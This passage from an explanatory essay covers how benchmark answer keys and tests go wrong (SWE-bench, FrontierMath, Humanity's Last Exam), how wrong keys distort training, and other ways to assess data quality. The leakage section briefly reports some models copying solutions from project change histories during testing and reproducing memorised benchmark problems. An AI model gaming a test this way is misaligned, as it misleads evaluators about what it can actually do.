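- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
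- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem came from a human fix for three bugs. The description covered one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% error rate covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of AI models, once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its entry *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

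OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers assessed each flagged task before looking at the AI analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

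Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any fault the filter missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, independently audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, perhaps because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had second reviewers check a random sample, and they found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10%, to be cautious.

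The true error rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, which may explain why the earlier reviewers missed so many errors.

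Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking was similar. A benchmark with many wrong answers can therefore still help compare models, even if it badly understates what they can do.

### Why errors collect among the hard problems

The better a model is, the more of its apparent failures come from errors in the key. Suppose 5% of a test's answers are wrong, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key:

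| Accuracy on questions with a correct key | Score on the test | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% |

This is why a strong model's failures are a good place to look for faults. For the same reason, a test or training set built from the questions that models fail will have a higher share of wrong answer keys. With the model in the second row, that share would rise from 5% to 34%.

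Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse and a team of experts found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse blames the incentives that the benchmark's developers gave question writers.

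### What a wrong key does in training

Training with verifiable rewards uses the same kinds of answer keys and test suites as benchmarks do. A wrong key that lowers a model's score in a benchmark can teach the model the wrong answer if it is used in training.

Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 but the answer key says 14, and the model makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek's R1-Zero made per problem. If all 16 attempts give 12, they all receive a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one attempt gives 14, it receives an advantage of 3.9, while each of the 15 correct attempts receives −0.26, so training moves the model towards the wrong answer. If the developer uses the key to filter solutions for a dataset, every solution kept for this problem will be wrong. A verifier that accepts no correct answers has a p* of zero on Feng and colleagues' measure, which means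 no generator is accurate enough for it.

When an answer key is wrong, making more attempts raises the chance that one of them matches it. If the model gives the key's wrong answer once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one match is 15% with 16 attempts and 92% with 256. Developers generate the most attempts for the hardest problems, where wrong keys are most common.

Faulty software tests do subtler damage. Rejecting some correct programs matters little if the programs that pass are correct. But when a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the task description, a model can pass only by guessing or remembering the name the human programmer used, and training will reward it for that. Such a test is especially bad at selecting data better than human work, because it rejects a neater fix that doesn't need the new function at all.

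None of the audits measured the effect of training on faulty keys. X-Coder improved even though people found that 12.7% of the expected outputs they checked were wrong, so models can tolerate some errors. Developers can discard every problem that their best model never solves, as X-Coder's developers did, but this removes good problems too. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, engineers found no serious fault in about 56 of the 138 hard problems.

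### Asking experts to inspect the data

If the key is unreliable, a developer can pay experts to read the data itself. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an inspection of this kind by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR showed AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified to four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. A developer who selected training data with the same tests would have kept them.

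METR recruited the four maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The maintainers covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 problems.

Research mathematics takes even longer to check. In June 2026, a project called First Proof published the results of a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems that were not in their training data. According to Nature, anonymous specialists in the relevant fields graded the answers. Scientific American reports that the paid graders met at Harvard for two days to speed up the process, which usually takes half a year or more per proof. If each system answered every problem, the panel graded 40 proofs. At that rate, the panel would need more than a month to grade OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and many would require specialists in other fields.

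By checking each step, an expert can confirm a proof they could not have found. When no such check exists, experts may mark down a good idea because it is unfamiliar, which is the limit Silver and Sutton described. Experts also cannot tell by inspection how much a model will learn from an example. X-Coder's model scored much higher after training on the long traces than on the short ones, though most experts would probably prefer a tidy solution to pages of trial and error.

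### Training matched models

To measure what a model learns, a developer can train identical models on two datasets and compare them. Patel and Han did this for collections of web text. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, designed a comparison of human and generated examples for four language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text and analysing its grammar:

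1. Six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote synthetic versions of the human datasets, using four kinds of prompt.
2. The researchers removed generated examples that were too similar to each other or to the human examples.
3. They trained the same small networks on human or synthetic examples.
4. They tested the networks on the human dataset's own test questions and, for three of the tasks, on text from another source. For sentiment, the second test used Yelp reviews.

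The second test makes the comparison fairer because the human training examples come from the same source as the first test, which gives them an advantage unrelated to quality. If a model trained on synthetic data did worse on the first test but better on the second, the synthetic data might be the better dataset for general use.

This kind of experiment takes little compute with small networks, although six generators, four prompts and four tasks already make 96 combinations. It takes a great deal of compute with large models, and small runs can lead to the wrong conclusion, as Microsoft AI found with its science-heavy mixture.

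Matched training also has Cunningham's problem. If people supplied the test answers, a synthetic dataset with more accurate labels than the human one could score lower because of that accuracy. And the result applies only to the model that was trained, since a small model may gain nothing from data that would help a much stronger one.

### Other reasons a score can rise

In their survey of how researchers evaluate generated data, Zhang and colleagues write that most evaluations only measure whether a model's scores improve on some task. Scores can improve for reasons other than better data.

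One problem is leakage, in which test questions or their answers get into the training data. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three had memorised parts of some problems or their human fixes. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests needed a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included memorised information about when the real project had added it.

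Synthetic data can leak test questions indirectly. If a generator has memorised a benchmark problem, it may produce a close copy when asked for a new exercise. Searching the data for the original wording will not find a copy with different names and numbers. Developers can avoid this by using a test written after they collected the data, as Abdin and colleagues did for phi-4 with competitions from November 2024. Even then, a model may find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

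Training data can also raise a score by resembling the format of the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, argues that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty is calculating correctly in the time allowed. Training on thousands of generated problems in the same style could therefore raise a model's AIME score without making it much better at proofs, which usually need more complex ideas.

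The rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this effect can be large, because training with rubrics helped at least four times as much on a test graded with rubrics as on multiple-choice questions. The two tests covered different subjects, which may account for part of the difference. The effect was small when DatologyAI added more conversational text. Developers can also make a gain look larger by choosing their tests. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a survey of 139 model releases in 2025, in which 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks were each used by only one developer.

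Saturation causes the opposite problem, because real improvements stop showing up in the score. A model that solved every SWE-bench Verified problem except the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit. On the day the corrected FrontierMath appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that developers can no longer measure progress with short, easily graded text questions that experts answer better than models.

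Many of these tests are still useful for comparing datasets meant for small models, because small models have room to improve on them. But data better than the best human work matters most for the strongest models, which have little room left to improve on these tests.

### Direct contests

A contest between two models has no maximum score and needs no answer key. AlphaGo Zero's wins against earlier Go programs showed that it was stronger than any of them. The nearest equivalent for language models is LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

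The number of comparisons needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Between two equal players, one player's win rate over n games varies by about 50%/√n, so it takes about 400 games to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even match, and about 2,500 to distinguish 52%. Go programs can play these games without people, but LMArena needs a person to read and judge every pair of answers.

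The *Digest* describes a 2026 preprint which found that LMArena's overall ranking mostly reflects who votes and what they ask about. In Go, the rules decide the winner, but a win still may not be due to the data, as with AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master. To test a dataset, the two players must differ only in their training data. Even then, a contest only covers the positions or questions that come up. KataGo beat strong opponents for years before anyone noticed its weakness with rings of stones.

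### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A developer can avoid both leakage and human errors in the answer key by asking questions whose answers nobody knew when the data was made. The model might predict the result of an experiment before a laboratory runs it, or forecast next month's inflation.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, applies this idea to mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 on a website devoted to the questions of Paul Erdős. All of them were unsolved in August 2026. A model scores a point by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, so no one needs to know the answer in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that the choice of problems is highly subjective.

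Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 per system. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Solving even one is strong evidence that a system can produce something people had not. But a score this low is of little use for comparing datasets. If one of two matched models solved two problems and the other solved four, the difference could easily be luck. The failures are also hard to interpret, since a problem might be slightly beyond the model or beyond anyone for decades.

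A successful proof does not show that better training data was the cause, because a longer search or a better way of using Lean could have the same effect. A problem also stops being a useful test once someone publishes a proof, because later models can learn it from their training data. Forecasts and experiments supply new questions indefinitely, but the developer has to wait for the results. If an experiment takes a year, newer models may have replaced both models it was meant to compare.
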